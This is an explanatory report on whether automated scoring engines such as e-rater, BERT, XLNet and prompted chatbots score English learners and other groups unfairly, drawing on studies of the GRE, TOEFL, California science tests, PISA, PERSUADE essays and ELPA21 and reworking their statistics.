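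Checking one human rating with e-rater keeps most of the benefit of a second human rater. In a 2004 study of 5,950 people who had taken the GRE twice, Brent Bridgeman of ETS tried to predict each person's writing score on one occasion from the ratings on the other. The prediction was within half a point for 72.9% of people with one human rating per essay, 75.5% with one human rating checked by e-rater, and 76.6% with two human ratings. With the check, ETS expected to need a second human rater for 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays, instead of for all of them, as before.

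The check does not remove e-rater's influence entirely, because e-rater's score still determines which human scores get a second look. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, and raters give it a 3 one-fifth of the time, a 4 three-fifths of the time and a 5 one-fifth of the time. A biased engine gives it a 3. The table shows the results, leaving out the rare essays that need a third rater.

| First human score | How often | Second human? | Average final score |
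|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | No | 3.0 |
| 4 | 60% | Yes | 4.0 |
| 5 | 20% | Yes | 4.5 |

The harsh score stands because the engine's score matches it, while a second rater brings the generous score down. The essay gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 4.5, or 3.9 on average. The engine's one-point error therefore lowers the writer's average score by only 0.1. It would have lowered it by 0.5 if the test had averaged one human score with the engine's score.

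ETS also tested the arrangement with a deliberately biased engine. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Attali, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) simulated training e-rater on a less able group of test takers. The need for additional human ratings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the overall writing score improved, perhaps because more essays had a second human rating. In this arrangement, the main effect of bias in the engine is that the testing organization pays for more human ratings.

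Using an engine to check a human rater's score does not protect against a bias that the raters share, because an engine trained on similar scores will tend to produce a score close to the first rater's, so that score will usually stand.

The TOEFL and the GMAT gave automated scores more weight. Enright and Quinlan (2010), in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, argued for using e-rater for one of the two ratings on the TOEFL's independent essay, in which test takers defended an opinion. According to the rule quoted by TOEFL Resources, ETS then averaged the human and e-rater scores and called in another human only if they differed by at least 1.5 points on a five-point scale. The GMAT also averaged the human and automated scores, and added a human rating if they were more than one point apart.

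Averaging one human rating with e-rater's score gave the best prediction in Bridgeman's GRE data, within half a point for 77.7% of test takers. But averaging also keeps half of any difference between e-rater and the human raters. If the GRE had averaged the scores, test takers in mainland China would have gained more than 0.2 points on the issue essay. On the TOEFL, a typical difference of a quarter of a standard deviation was far too small to bring in another rater.

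ETS may not have kept the stricter rule on the GRE. Perelman wrote in 2020, in another passage that TOEFL Resources quotes, that e-rater provided half of the final score. If ETS averaged the human and e-rater scores only when they were within half a point, e-rater could change an essay's score by at most a quarter of a point.

All three tests have changed since these studies. In 2023 the GRE dropped the argument essay, the TOEFL replaced the independent essay with a shorter task, and the GMAT introduced a new edition with no essay.

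## Short answers in California science and German reading tests

Penalizing grammatical errors is much harder to defend on a science or reading test than on the TOEFL, because only the TOEFL is meant to measure grammar. Written answers on science and reading tests are usually a sentence or two long, and raters score them for content on a short scale such as 0 to 2.

In the largest study of short answers, an engine with plenty of training data reproduced the gap in human scores almost exactly. Engines with little training data widened the gap in some cases and narrowed it in others, and telling which of those changes were unfair takes some analysis.

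### Four training sets for the same science questions

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, studied 21 eighth-grade questions from the California Science Test. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to predict the human scores. They trained it on four sets of answers: English learners' answers only, other students' answers only, the natural mix of the two, and a balanced mix with equal numbers from each group.

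In the natural mix, learners wrote only about 14% of the answers to the California questions, according to *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers. If an engine underscores learners because it was trained on too little of their writing, training it on a balanced mix should help.

The questions fell into three groups, with about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 learner answers each. Guo and colleagues used the human score gap as their baseline. The table shows the average gaps for the largest and smallest samples, in points on the 0-to-2 scale.

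| Learner answers per question | Who or what scored the answers | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | Human raters | 0.539 |
| About 30,000 | BERT, natural mix | 0.543 |
| About 200 | Human raters | 0.490 |
| About 200 | BERT, balanced mix | 0.373 |
| About 200 | BERT, learners only | 0.143 |

With 30,000 learner answers, the gap was 0.004 points wider in the machine's scores than in the raters', a difference of less than 1% of the gap. Guo and colleagues concluded that the engine added no bias and did not distort the gap when the sample was large enough. They considered 1,000 learner answers per question enough and saw reason for concern only at 200.

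### Five questions are too few

The conclusion about the middle group is weak because that group contained only five questions. The researchers compared the human and machine gaps with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between the two gaps on each question, ranks the differences by size, and compares the total ranks of the positive and negative differences.

If the engine has no tendency either way, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so five questions have 2⁵, or 32, equally likely patterns of signs. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest p-value that an exact two-sided test can give is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the engine had doubled the gap on all five questions.

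It is also unclear how many questions the other groups contained, because the paper's abstract and methods section give different numbers. The reported p-values are consistent with six questions in the group with the largest samples, five in the middle group and ten in the group with the smallest. If these counts are right, the test on the largest samples could reach significance only if all six differences were in the same direction. For that group, the size of the difference is better evidence, and it is tiny.

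Each sample size also came with its own set of questions, so the questions with 200 learner answers may have been harder for a machine to score for reasons unrelated to sample size. To isolate the effect of sample size, researchers would need to train an engine on large and small samples of answers to the same question.

Even a perfect match at 30,000 would not show that the gap in human scores, more than half a point on a two-point scale, was fair. Some of the gap presumably reflects what the students knew about science, since students still learning English have had less access to lessons taught in English. The raters could also have marked them down for their English.

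### Distortion or correction?

With 200 learner answers, the balanced model narrowed the gap by about a quarter and the learner-only model by about 70%. Guo and colleagues treat this narrowing as a distortion, but it could be a correction if the human raters marked answers down for poor English.

A small score gap is good only if the engine can still distinguish good answers from bad ones, and the learner-only model was too inaccurate to show that it could. It gave the same score as the human rater only about 54% of the time, on a scale with three possible scores. If 54% of the answers deserved a 0, an engine that gave every answer a 0 would be just as accurate and have no score gap, without distinguishing good answers from bad ones at all.

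The learner-only model probably narrowed the gap by lowering other students' scores, which doesn't help English learners. According to Wang and colleagues, fewer than 4% of learners' answers to a typical California question earned a 2, the top score, so a set of 200 would contain about eight. A model trained on so few top answers will rarely give the top score, and this most affects the students who write the most top answers.

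The balanced model is harder to judge. It narrowed the gap from 0.490 to about 0.37, but random error alone narrows a gap, as it did for the simulated engine that added noise to the scores of spoken answers. If an engine's errors are random, and its scores have the same spread as the raters' and correlate with them at r, the gap shrinks to r times its original size. A correlation of 0.76 would produce the narrowing seen here. The balanced model could therefore have narrowed the gap without correcting any unfair ratings.

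Balancing also shrinks the training set. If researchers use each answer once, 200 learner answers allow a balanced set of 400 answers, while a set with the natural 14% share of learners would have about 1,400. The balanced model may have done worse only because it had less training data.

Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, found a similar problem with a different kind of skewed sample. They trained some engines only on argumentative essays by German secondary students with high scores on a cognitive ability test, and others only on essays by students with low scores. These engines did not show bias, but they were very inaccurate for students unlike those in the training set. Engines trained on essays by all the students treated no subgroup unfairly by the study's measures.

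Training a model on only one group could still help investigate the raters. Suppose raters take 0.2 points off every English learner's answer because of its English. A model trained only on other students' answers would have no examples of that penalty. If it ranked learners' answers accurately but scored them 0.2 points higher than the raters did, that would suggest the raters were penalizing learners' English. It would not prove it, because the model might score unfamiliar phrasing too high or too low. But independent experts could then score the answers on which the model and the raters disagreed, judging only the science.

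### Learners' best answers

Averages can also hide what happens to the few learners who answer very well. Wang and colleagues looked at these learners directly and came closer to isolating the effect of sample size.

They took five of the largest California questions, each with about 200,000 answers, and trained BERT on 1% of the training data in its natural mix. That is about 1,400 answers per question, roughly 210 of them by learners. By Wang and colleagues' counts, only about 5 to 26 of those learner answers would have had a score of 2. The test set stayed large, at 15% of all answers.

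BERT agreed with the human raters on 89% to 94% of the answers, but it widened the score gap on all five questions, by 0.003 to 0.028 points. The average increase was 0.014 points, compared with 0.004 for the natural-mix model trained on the largest samples in the earlier study. The two sets of questions may not be identical, but the comparison suggests that more data reduces the problem and that the problem was small even with less data.

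Wang and colleagues also measured the gap in the share of students who receive a 2. An engine changes a group's share by awarding undeserved 2s and by missing deserved ones, so:

widening = (others' undeserved 2s − others' missed 2s) − (learners' undeserved 2s − learners' missed 2s)

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 answers by learners deserve a 2, compared with 200 of every 1,000 answers by other students. The engine gives learners 5 undeserved 2s and misses 10 deserved ones, so their total falls to 35. It gives other students 25 undeserved 2s and misses 20 deserved ones, so their total rises to 205. The gap grows from 160 to 170 per 1,000, or by one percentage point. The real engine widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of the gap in the human scores.

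The increase was statistically significant on each of the five questions across ten training runs, so it did not depend on the random starting point of any one run. Five questions are still a small sample.

Wang and colleagues blame the scarcity of top answers by learners. Training minimizes the average error over all answers, so a few unusual ones have almost no influence, and the engine learns what a top answer looks like from other students. They also found that a classifier could distinguish learners' answers from other students' answers with the same human score fairly well (area under the curve of about 0.8). They take this as evidence that the two groups express the same content in different language. The result does show that an engine could pick up on learners' language, but the content may differ too, because learners score lower overall and so a learner's score of 2 is more likely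 to be partly luck.

A simpler mechanism could also widen the gap. BERT gives each possible score a probability, and the engine reports the most probable one. Suppose some borderline answers by learners have a 40% chance of deserving a 2, while some by other students have a 60% chance. Even if the engine estimates both chances perfectly, it will give a 2 to none of the first set and all of the second, turning a true difference of 20 percentage points into one of 100. Reporting the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would avoid this.

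### Adding artificial answers

The follow-up tested a remedy called BRIDGE. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, rewrote the scientific content of another student's top answer in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model discarded rewrites that did not look like a student's work. The researchers added 20 of the remaining answers to the training set for each question, labeled as learner answers with a score of 2.

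They compared BRIDGE with three alternatives: adding 20 real top answers by learners, adding copies of the top learner answers already in the set, and adding paraphrases of those answers. The table gives averages over the five questions, calculated from the published results.

| Answers added | Widening of the score gap, in points | Widening of the gap in 2s, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | 1.2 |
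| 20 real answers | 0.008 | 0.9 |
| 20 copies | 0.014 | 1.2 |
| 20 paraphrases | 0.017 | 1.3 |
| 20 BRIDGE answers | 0.005 | 0.7 |

Copies and paraphrases did not help, presumably because they contained little new. BRIDGE did slightly better than real answers, although a difference that small could easily come from random variation between training runs. Overall accuracy barely changed. On one question, BRIDGE made the gap in 2s slightly worse.

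On another question, the widening in 2s fell just below zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the engine no longer underscored the best learners. But their equation would give the same result if the engine still missed some of the learners' best answers and gave undeserved 2s to an equal number of weaker ones. This may have happened, because adding 20 top answers to a training set that contained perhaps 5 or 10 overstates how often learners earn a 2. To rule it out, the researchers would need to report the missed and undeserved 2s separately.

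### German reading answers

PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. According to *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024), PISA 2018 scored about a quarter of its written answers automatically.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring* (Andersen, Mang and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and human scores for 38,722 answers by students in Germany to PISA reading questions, to see whether the machine's errors favored any group. Students who spoke mainly a foreign language at home got slightly higher machine scores than their answers warranted.

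The proposed explanation is that these students gave more wrong answers. On a question that raters mark right or wrong, an engine can only raise the score of a wrong answer and can only lower the score of a right one. A group with more wrong answers therefore has more to gain from the engine's mistakes:

net gain = (share of wrong answers × error rate on wrong answers) − (share of right answers × error rate on right answers)

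For example, suppose an engine misjudges 10% of all answers, right or wrong, in every group. In a group that gets 600 of 1,000 answers wrong, it marks 60 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong, a net gain of 20 correct answers. In a group that gets 400 of 1,000 wrong, it marks 40 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong, a net loss of 20. The engine narrows the gap between the groups even though its error rate is the same for both.

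This advantage helps only students who answer incorrectly, so a school that used the scores to find children who needed help with reading would miss some of them. In the example, an immigrant's child who answers correctly has the same 10% chance of losing the point as any other student who answers correctly.

The engine's scores would also seem too high if raters had wrongly rejected some answers for clumsy German. Experts could check this by reviewing the answers that the engine marked right and the raters marked wrong. If the arithmetic fully explains the high scores, most of those answers should really be wrong.

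Home language is also a less accurate measure of proficiency than California's official English-learner status. Many students who speak Turkish or Russian with their parents have attended German schools since they were six and write German as well as their classmates.

Scoring accuracy also varies with the quality of the answer. Gurin Schleifer and Ariely (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that engines do well on answers that are completely right or completely wrong but much worse on those in between, whereas two human raters agree about equally well at every level. The drop was largest for prompted models that had seen only a few scored examples and smallest for fine-tuned models. A group that writes many partly correct answers will therefore get less accurate scores, even if wording has no effect on how the engine scores them.

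### Correct physics in weak German

The most direct evidence on wording comes from a much smaller study, *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), which used 116 explanations by ninth graders in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut whose radio has failed can't be heard when he shouts, but can be heard faintly once he presses his helmet against his colleague's.

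An expert gave each explanation two scores, one from 0 to 2 for the physics and one from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling and punctuation. The researchers then used eleven engines to score the physics. They trained nine small models on the expert's scores and prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

Among explanations with the same expert score for physics, all eleven engines were more likely to underscore those in weaker German, and the effect was statistically significant for five. Each point lower on the language scale multiplied the odds that an engine would underscore the physics rather than match the expert by between 1.3 and 3.9. If an engine had a 10% chance of underscoring one explanation rather than matching the expert, its chance would be about 13% to 30% for an explanation with equally good physics but a language score one point lower.

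The agreement among the engines is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eleven scored the same 116 explanations. If the expert scored the physics in a few clumsily written answers too generously, every engine would appear to score those answers too low.

This comparison is also matched, but regression toward the mean is less of a problem than usual. A second expert rescored about a third of the explanations and agreed very closely with the first, so luck played only a small part in the scores. But a three-point scale is coarse, so among explanations that earned a 1, the better-written ones may also have contained slightly better physics, and an engine could have responded to that.

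The expert's language ratings arguably measured some understanding of physics too. The vocabulary score rewarded precise and appropriate scientific terms, and a student who writes that "the vibrations pass through the helmets" shows a little more understanding than one who writes that "the noise goes across." Feser and Tschisgale acknowledge that language and physics understanding are hard to separate. The study also did not compare German learners with native speakers, so it shows a risk for language learners but does not measure whether they were disadvantaged.

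Simple mistakes seem to matter much less. Feser and Tschisgale cite several studies in which spelling and minor grammar errors had little effect on the content scores of trained models. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), researchers added artificial spelling errors to answers on a test not meant to assess spelling. The average score from an engine based on a large language model hardly changed until they had corrupted more than about 30% of the characters.

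That is reassuring for poor spellers, but English learners have difficulties beyond spelling. A learner who does not know the word "evaporate" may write "the water go up and is not there," and a scoring engine has to recognize the idea without the usual vocabulary. The evidence on prompted models is mixed. Feser and Tschisgale report that Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) found no difference in the accuracy of content scores between native and non-native speakers. Wang and others (2026), however, found that prompted models gave language more weight than human raters did.

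Feser and Tschisgale call for experiments that vary the language of an explanation while keeping its content the same, as Johnson and VanBrackle did with essays. BRIDGE's rewriting step could produce such pairs of explanations with little effort, though experts would have to confirm that each rewrite left the scientific content unchanged.

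## A fine-tuned language model on American school essays

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, found that a fine-tuned language model scored English learners slightly lower than other students whose essays had the same human score. This does not show that the model added bias, because random error in the human scores would produce a difference of about this size even if the model's average score for each group exactly matched the raters' average.

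### The essays and the model

The essays come from PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Students answered one of 15 essay questions. According to *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), eight questions asked them to argue from their own reasoning and seven gave them source texts. Trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 6.

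PERSUADE also records most students' gender, race, family income, disability and English-learner status. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, knew of only one other public essay collection with such information. English learners wrote about 9% of the essays. The raters gave those essays an average score of 2.69, compared with 3.35 for other students' essays.

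Kwako and Ormerod work at Cambium Assessment, the company behind the Texas engine, but they tested a different model, XLNet, a 2019 language model that can process longer texts than BERT. They fine-tuned it on 12,422 essays, used another 3,106 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 10,356.

XLNet's kappa with the human scores was 0.864 overall. On individual questions it ranged from 0.755 to 0.875, excluding one question with only seven test essays. The kappa between two human raters was only 0.745, but the comparison favors the model. PERSUADE contains only a final score for each essay. If that score combines the two ratings, it contains less chance error than either rating alone and is easier to predict.

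### A lower score for the same human score

Kwako and Ormerod weighted the essays to compare students with the same human score. If 40% of English learners' essays received a 2 but only 20% of other students' essays did, each of the other students' 2s would count double. After weighting, both groups have the same distribution of human scores, so differences in human scores can't explain any remaining difference in the machine scores.

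The remaining difference was 0.10 standard deviations against English learners, with a standard error of 0.04. This difference would be significant in an ordinary test, since it is 2.5 times its standard error. Kwako and Ormerod used stricter methods and did not find it significant.

Kwako and Ormerod used cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for the possibility that the model makes similar errors on related essays. With only a few clusters of related essays, a difference must be many times its standard error to be statistically significant. Kwako and Ormerod do not specify their clusters, but there must have been few, because even a difference of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.03 was not significant.

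They also corrected for making many comparisons, using the Benjamini-Hochberg method. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of tests

That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. If only one of the seven results is significant, its p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Two of the seven overall comparisons were significant. Among students with the same human scores, XLNet scored girls 0.06 higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. These differences are smaller than the one for English learners, but the estimates are more precise.

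So the lack of statistical significance is poor evidence that the difference for English learners is zero, and the results for individual questions suggest that it is not zero. The table shows the eleven questions that have a figure for English learners.

| Essay question | Kappa | Difference for learners | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring Venus | 0.856 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| Community service | 0.800 | −0.15 | 0.07 |
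| Facial action coding system | 0.865 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Distance learning | 0.875 | −0.28 | 0.10 |
| Summer projects | 0.813 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Cell phones at school | 0.800 | −0.19 | 0.03 |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 0.779 | −0.26 | 0.11 |
| The face on Mars | 0.818 | −0.33 | 0.09 |
| Driverless cars | 0.774 | −0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 0.815 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
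| "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves" | 0.755 | −0.31 | 0.09 |

None of the eleven results was significant on its own, but all are negative. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all eleven having the same sign would be 1 in 1,024. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but regression toward the mean would also push all of them below zero.

The overall difference of 0.10 is smaller than most of the differences in the table, whose median is 0.19, partly because a few questions dominate the overall result. According to Yang and colleagues, learners wrote 22% to 28% of the essays on three questions, but no more than about 7% on the nine others they studied. Judging by the number of essays, the three were probably those on Venus, facial coding and distance learning. The first two have the smallest differences in the table.

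### How much comes from the matching itself

The formula for matched comparisons gives the difference to expect from an engine that reproduces each group's average exactly. Kwako and Ormerod published most of the numbers required for this calculation but did not do it themselves.

The human score gap is 3.35 − 2.69, or 0.66 points. The study does not give the standard deviation of the scores. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports standard deviations between 0.95 and 1.20 for racial groups on seven of the questions, so 1.1 is a reasonable estimate. The gap is then about 0.6 standard deviations.

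If XLNet's scores are as spread out as the human scores, the correlation between them is about the same as XLNet's kappa, 0.864, and the expected difference is (1 − 0.864) × 0.6, or 0.08. If XLNet's scores are bunched toward the average, as a regression model's usually are, a kappa of 0.864 implies an r² of about 0.76, and the expected difference is (1 − 0.76) × 0.6, or 0.14. Kwako and Ormerod found a difference of 0.10, which is between these two values.

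The next table shows the same calculation for the other groups. The second column comes from the paper's appendix, the third from the formula, and the last from the paper's results.

| Comparison | Human score gap, in points | Expected from matching alone, in SDs | Found, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners and others | −0.66 | −0.08 to −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Low-income students and others | −0.67 | −0.08 to −0.15 | −0.10 |
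| Students with disabilities and others | −0.61 | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Latino and White students | −0.34 | −0.04 to −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Black and White students | −0.30 | −0.04 to −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.03 to +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Asian and White students | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 |

In six of the seven comparisons, the group with the lower human average also received lower machine scores after matching, as the formula predicts, and the differences are close to the predicted sizes. Low-income students and English learners trailed their comparison groups by almost the same amount in human scores, and by the same amount in machine scores after matching.

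Asian students are the exception. Raters scored them slightly lower than White students on average, but XLNet scored them higher after matching. Their essays were also the longest, averaging 504 words compared with 427 for White students, so XLNet may have weighted length more heavily than the raters did. Alternatively, the groups may have answered different questions, which would make the averages misleading. On the seven questions that Badola and colleagues used, Asian students scored higher than White students.

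Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet magnified the differences between groups, but a matched comparison alone can't establish this. Working backward from the 0.10 gives only a small change in the gap between learners and other students, somewhere between 0.02 standard deviations wider and 0.04 narrower. They could check this directly by publishing each group's average score from XLNet next to its average from human raters.

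Added bias is more plausible in the results for single questions. The median kappa in the first table is 0.81. With that kappa and the same gap of 0.6, the expected difference is 0.11 to 0.19. The median difference found was 0.19, at the top of that range, so a small real penalty could account for part of it. To find out, researchers would need the human score gap on each question, and preferably both raters' scores so that they could correct for chance error, as Johnson and McCaffrey recommend.

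Kwako and Ormerod claim only to measure bias relative to the human scores. They acknowledge that XLNet could be fairer than the raters even where its scores differ from theirs. Checking this would require test questions known to be unbiased, and they knew of no public essay collection that included any.

### Can the model identify English learners?

A scoring engine can treat English learners differently as a group only if something in their essays sets them apart. So Kwako and Ormerod tested whether XLNet's internal representation of an essay contained information about the student who wrote it.

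XLNet turns an essay into a long list of numbers, and a final layer weights these numbers to produce the score. The researchers kept everything before the final layer fixed. They replaced that layer with a new one, called a probe, and trained it to predict whether the writer was an English learner.

On the distance-learning question, the probe's predictions of who was an English learner agreed with students' actual status at a kappa of 0.75. On the other questions with data on learners, kappa was between 0 and 0.33. Some of the low values may reflect a shortage of learners, since a probe trained on very few of them can usually be right by predicting that nobody is one. But this does not explain the low values on the Venus and facial coding questions, which probably had nearly as large a share of learners as the distance-learning question.

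A successful probe shows that the model contains information about whether a writer is an English learner, but the model may not use that information to score essays. Suppose XLNet represented each essay with just two numbers, one for the quality of the argument and one for how often the writer leaves out articles. A probe could identify many English learners from the second number, but that number would have no effect on the score if the final layer gave it a weight of zero.

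The probe may also have detected little more than essay quality. Learners' essays score lower on average, so any representation that predicts scores will also predict learner status to some extent. Kwako and Ormerod did not compare learners with other students who had the same score, and they say they can't tell whether XLNet uses the information.

They suggest an experiment that would help. If α is the list of weights that produces the score and α̃ is the list that predicts learner status, researchers could replace the scoring weights with:

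new α = α − [(α · α̃) / (α̃ · α̃)] × α̃

The dots mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. With the new weights, the score no longer depends on the combination of numbers that the probe used. If learners' scores rise, XLNet was relying on that combination, and if they hardly change, it was not. A rise would not prove unfairness, because the combination might reflect grammar errors that raters are supposed to penalize under the rubric. In that case, removing it would make the scores less accurate.

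### Spoken English, with other tasks as the baseline

The year before, in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied ELPA21, an English-proficiency test for English learners in several US states. Each student had also taken listening, reading and writing tasks, so the researchers could compare students of similar proficiency without relying on the speaking scores in question. PERSUADE can't provide this baseline.

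The study sampled 8,377 students in grades 2 and 3 and 6,623 in grades 9 to 12, who each completed three speaking tasks. Human raters listened to the answers, while BERT scored automatic transcripts of them. All the students were English learners, so the study compared nine first-language groups with the largest group, Spanish speakers, and not with native English speakers.

The researchers sorted students into ten bands by their proficiency on the other tasks. Within each band, they subtracted the Spanish speakers' average speaking score from the other group's average. They then averaged these differences, giving most weight to the bands with the most students from the other group. Finally, they divided the result by the standard deviation.

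In grades 9 to 12, the human scores already differed by first language. The average absolute difference from Spanish speakers was 0.196 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual standards for differential item functioning. Nearly every other group did better on the speaking tasks than Spanish speakers of similar proficiency. BERT increased the average difference by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039). In grades 2 and 3, the differences in human scores were smaller, and BERT did not significantly increase them.

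This is better evidence of added bias than the PERSUADE result, because both sets of scores are compared with the same outside baseline. If BERT added bias, the amount was about an eighth of the difference already in the human scores. No single language group showed a significant difference between human and machine scores.

Even this small increase may not be unfair. The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations, and chance error in human ratings spreads the scores out, which makes the same difference in points smaller by that measure. If BERT's scores varied 11% less than the raters', a difference of 0.196 standard deviations would rise to about 0.22 with no change in points. The increase was significant on only one task, the longest in grades 9 to 12, where BERT was more accurate than a second human rater.

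It is also unclear whether the human scores were biased. Some students may read English better than they speak it, and how common this is could vary with first language and schooling. The study does make it less likely that raters marked students down for their accents alone, because an engine that received only the words should then have reduced the differences, and it did not.

State testing agencies could use the same design for writing. Texas, for example, could compare emergent bilingual students' essay scores with those of other students who did equally well on the rest of the test, once with human scores and once with machine scores.

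### Nine other engines on the same essays

Yang and colleagues tested nine scoring engines on 20,626 PERSUADE essays. They trained five on essays answering the same question as the essays being scored, and four only on essays answering other questions. Like Loukina and colleagues, they calculated the share of the variation in each engine's errors explained by the student's group, first across all essays and then among essays with the same human score.

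Of the six questions with the most essays, only the one with the largest share of learners, probably the question on distance learning, produced significant matched differences for learners. The engines trained on that question included two based on BERT and a third neural network. For these three, learner status explained 6% to 8% of the variation in errors after the researchers controlled for the human score, but it had no significant effect overall.

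Regression toward the mean produces this pattern. These engines did not detectably change the average gap between learners and other students, although a small change could have gone unnoticed. If this was the distance-learning question, the matching probably also produced most of XLNet's difference of 0.28 on it.

Yang and colleagues recommend a feature-based engine for scoring new essay questions, partly because it seemed fair. They based that judgment mainly on family income, and the engine's results for English learners were less favorable. On the same six questions, its typical error was on average 0.11 points larger for English learners than for other students, compared with 0.045 points larger for the most accurate engine, a version of BERT trained on each question. The comparison is not quite even, because the feature-based engine had no training essays on the question it was scoring.

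The results for a neural network called SKIPFLOW-LSTM on the question with the most learners can't be right. Reportedly, learner status explained 32% of the variation in its errors, and its average error was 0.95 points smaller for learners than for other students. Errors can't be below zero, so the average error for other students would have to be at least 0.95. Those students wrote 72% of the essays, so the average for everyone would have to be at least 0.68, but the reported figure was only 0.53. Someone probably compared scores on two different scales, so these figures should not count as evidence that the engine was biased.

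*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports no bias by language, gender or task in the main set of essays from a French certification test, a favorable result like Schaller and colleagues' for German school essays. It also suggests that the engines' errors were related to how many vocabulary mistakes an essay contained. Comparing group averages could miss this problem if every language group included both careful and error-prone writers.

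### Attempts to reduce bias

In his dissertation, Kwako (2023), in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, tried two ways of reducing the differences in the ELPA21 speaking scores. The first, adversarial training, rewards a model for scoring accurately and penalizes it for representing answers in a way that reveals the speaker's group. In simplified form, training minimizes:

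total loss = scoring error − λ × error in guessing the group

A larger λ rewards the model more for making the group hard to guess. The method had no significant effect on the scores. One likely reason is that the model held little information about first language to remove. When Kwako trained BERT to identify students' first language, it predicted "Spanish" for nearly all of them. But half the students did speak Spanish, so smaller differences between the other groups could have gone undetected.

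His second method averaged BERT's score with a score predicted from the student's listening, reading and writing results. If BERT gave an answer a 4 and the prediction was a 2, equal weighting would produce a 3. The more weight Kwako gave the prediction, the smaller the differences between language groups became. They disappeared when the prediction had all the weight, but the speaking score then no longer depended on what the student said.

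Kwako argues that whether to remove a difference depends on its cause. If a task favors some students because it requires quantitative reasoning, an English test should reduce that advantage. If those students speak better English, removing the difference would make the test less valid. He could not determine which explanation was right for ELPA21.

Another approach is to train a model to represent essays of similar quality in similar ways, whoever wrote them. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) does this with two collections. One contains argumentative essays by native speakers and learners, and the other contains only learners' essays, scored for English proficiency. The researchers put both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them. But a 0.5 for proficiency may not mean the same as a 0.5 for argument. If the scales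 don't match, the model will learn to treat unequal essays as equal, and a smaller measured difference between groups won't show that the scores are fairer.

Badola and colleagues, at ETS, added artificial essays to the training set, as BRIDGE did for science answers, but they worked with racial groups rather than English learners. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o essays by students of one racial group and had the models guess the group and generate new essays in a similar style. They added the new essays for every group except White students to about 10,900 real PERSUADE essays, then fine-tuned a small language model on the combined set.

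Without the artificial essays, the engine scored every group about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the raters did. With them, the difference fell to between −0.02 and 0.09, depending on the group and the set of artificial essays. It also fell for White students, for whom the researchers had added no artificial essays. Essays for which the chatbot had guessed the wrong race helped about as much as the others.

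The method corrected the engine's general tendency to score too high, but it did not make the scoring more equal across groups. The most and least overscored groups were 0.03 standard deviations apart before the change and 0.03 to 0.07 apart afterward. Lowering every score by 0.15 standard deviations would have brought all five groups within 0.03 of the raters' averages.

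## Chatbots that score essays from instructions alone

XLNet could have learned any bias it showed from the raters' scores it was trained on. A prompted model has not been trained on such scores, so if it scores English learners lower than a test's raters did, the difference must come from its general training, the instructions, or how it uses the scale.

A chatbot that wasn't trained specifically to match human scores may still reproduce the bias of human raters. Many prompts include a few essays with their human scores, which show the model what the raters rewarded. The model's training data may also contain public essay collections such as PERSUADE, along with their scores. Even without seeing scores from a particular test, a model could pick up a prejudice common among teachers from the human writing it was trained on.

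Still, a score gap equal to the human raters' is more informative when it comes from a prompted model than from a fine-tuned one, which is trained to reproduce those raters' scores. If a prompted model produces the same gap without that training, the gap is less likely to be a quirk of those particular raters.

### Agreement with raters varies enormously

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of prompted models and found kappas for agreement with human raters from 0.00 to 0.97. The highest kappa comes from *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025), which compared closed models such as GPT-4 (released in March 2023) with models that anyone can download. Llama 3 70B, one of the downloadable models, released in April 2024, reached 0.97 after seeing three scored examples.

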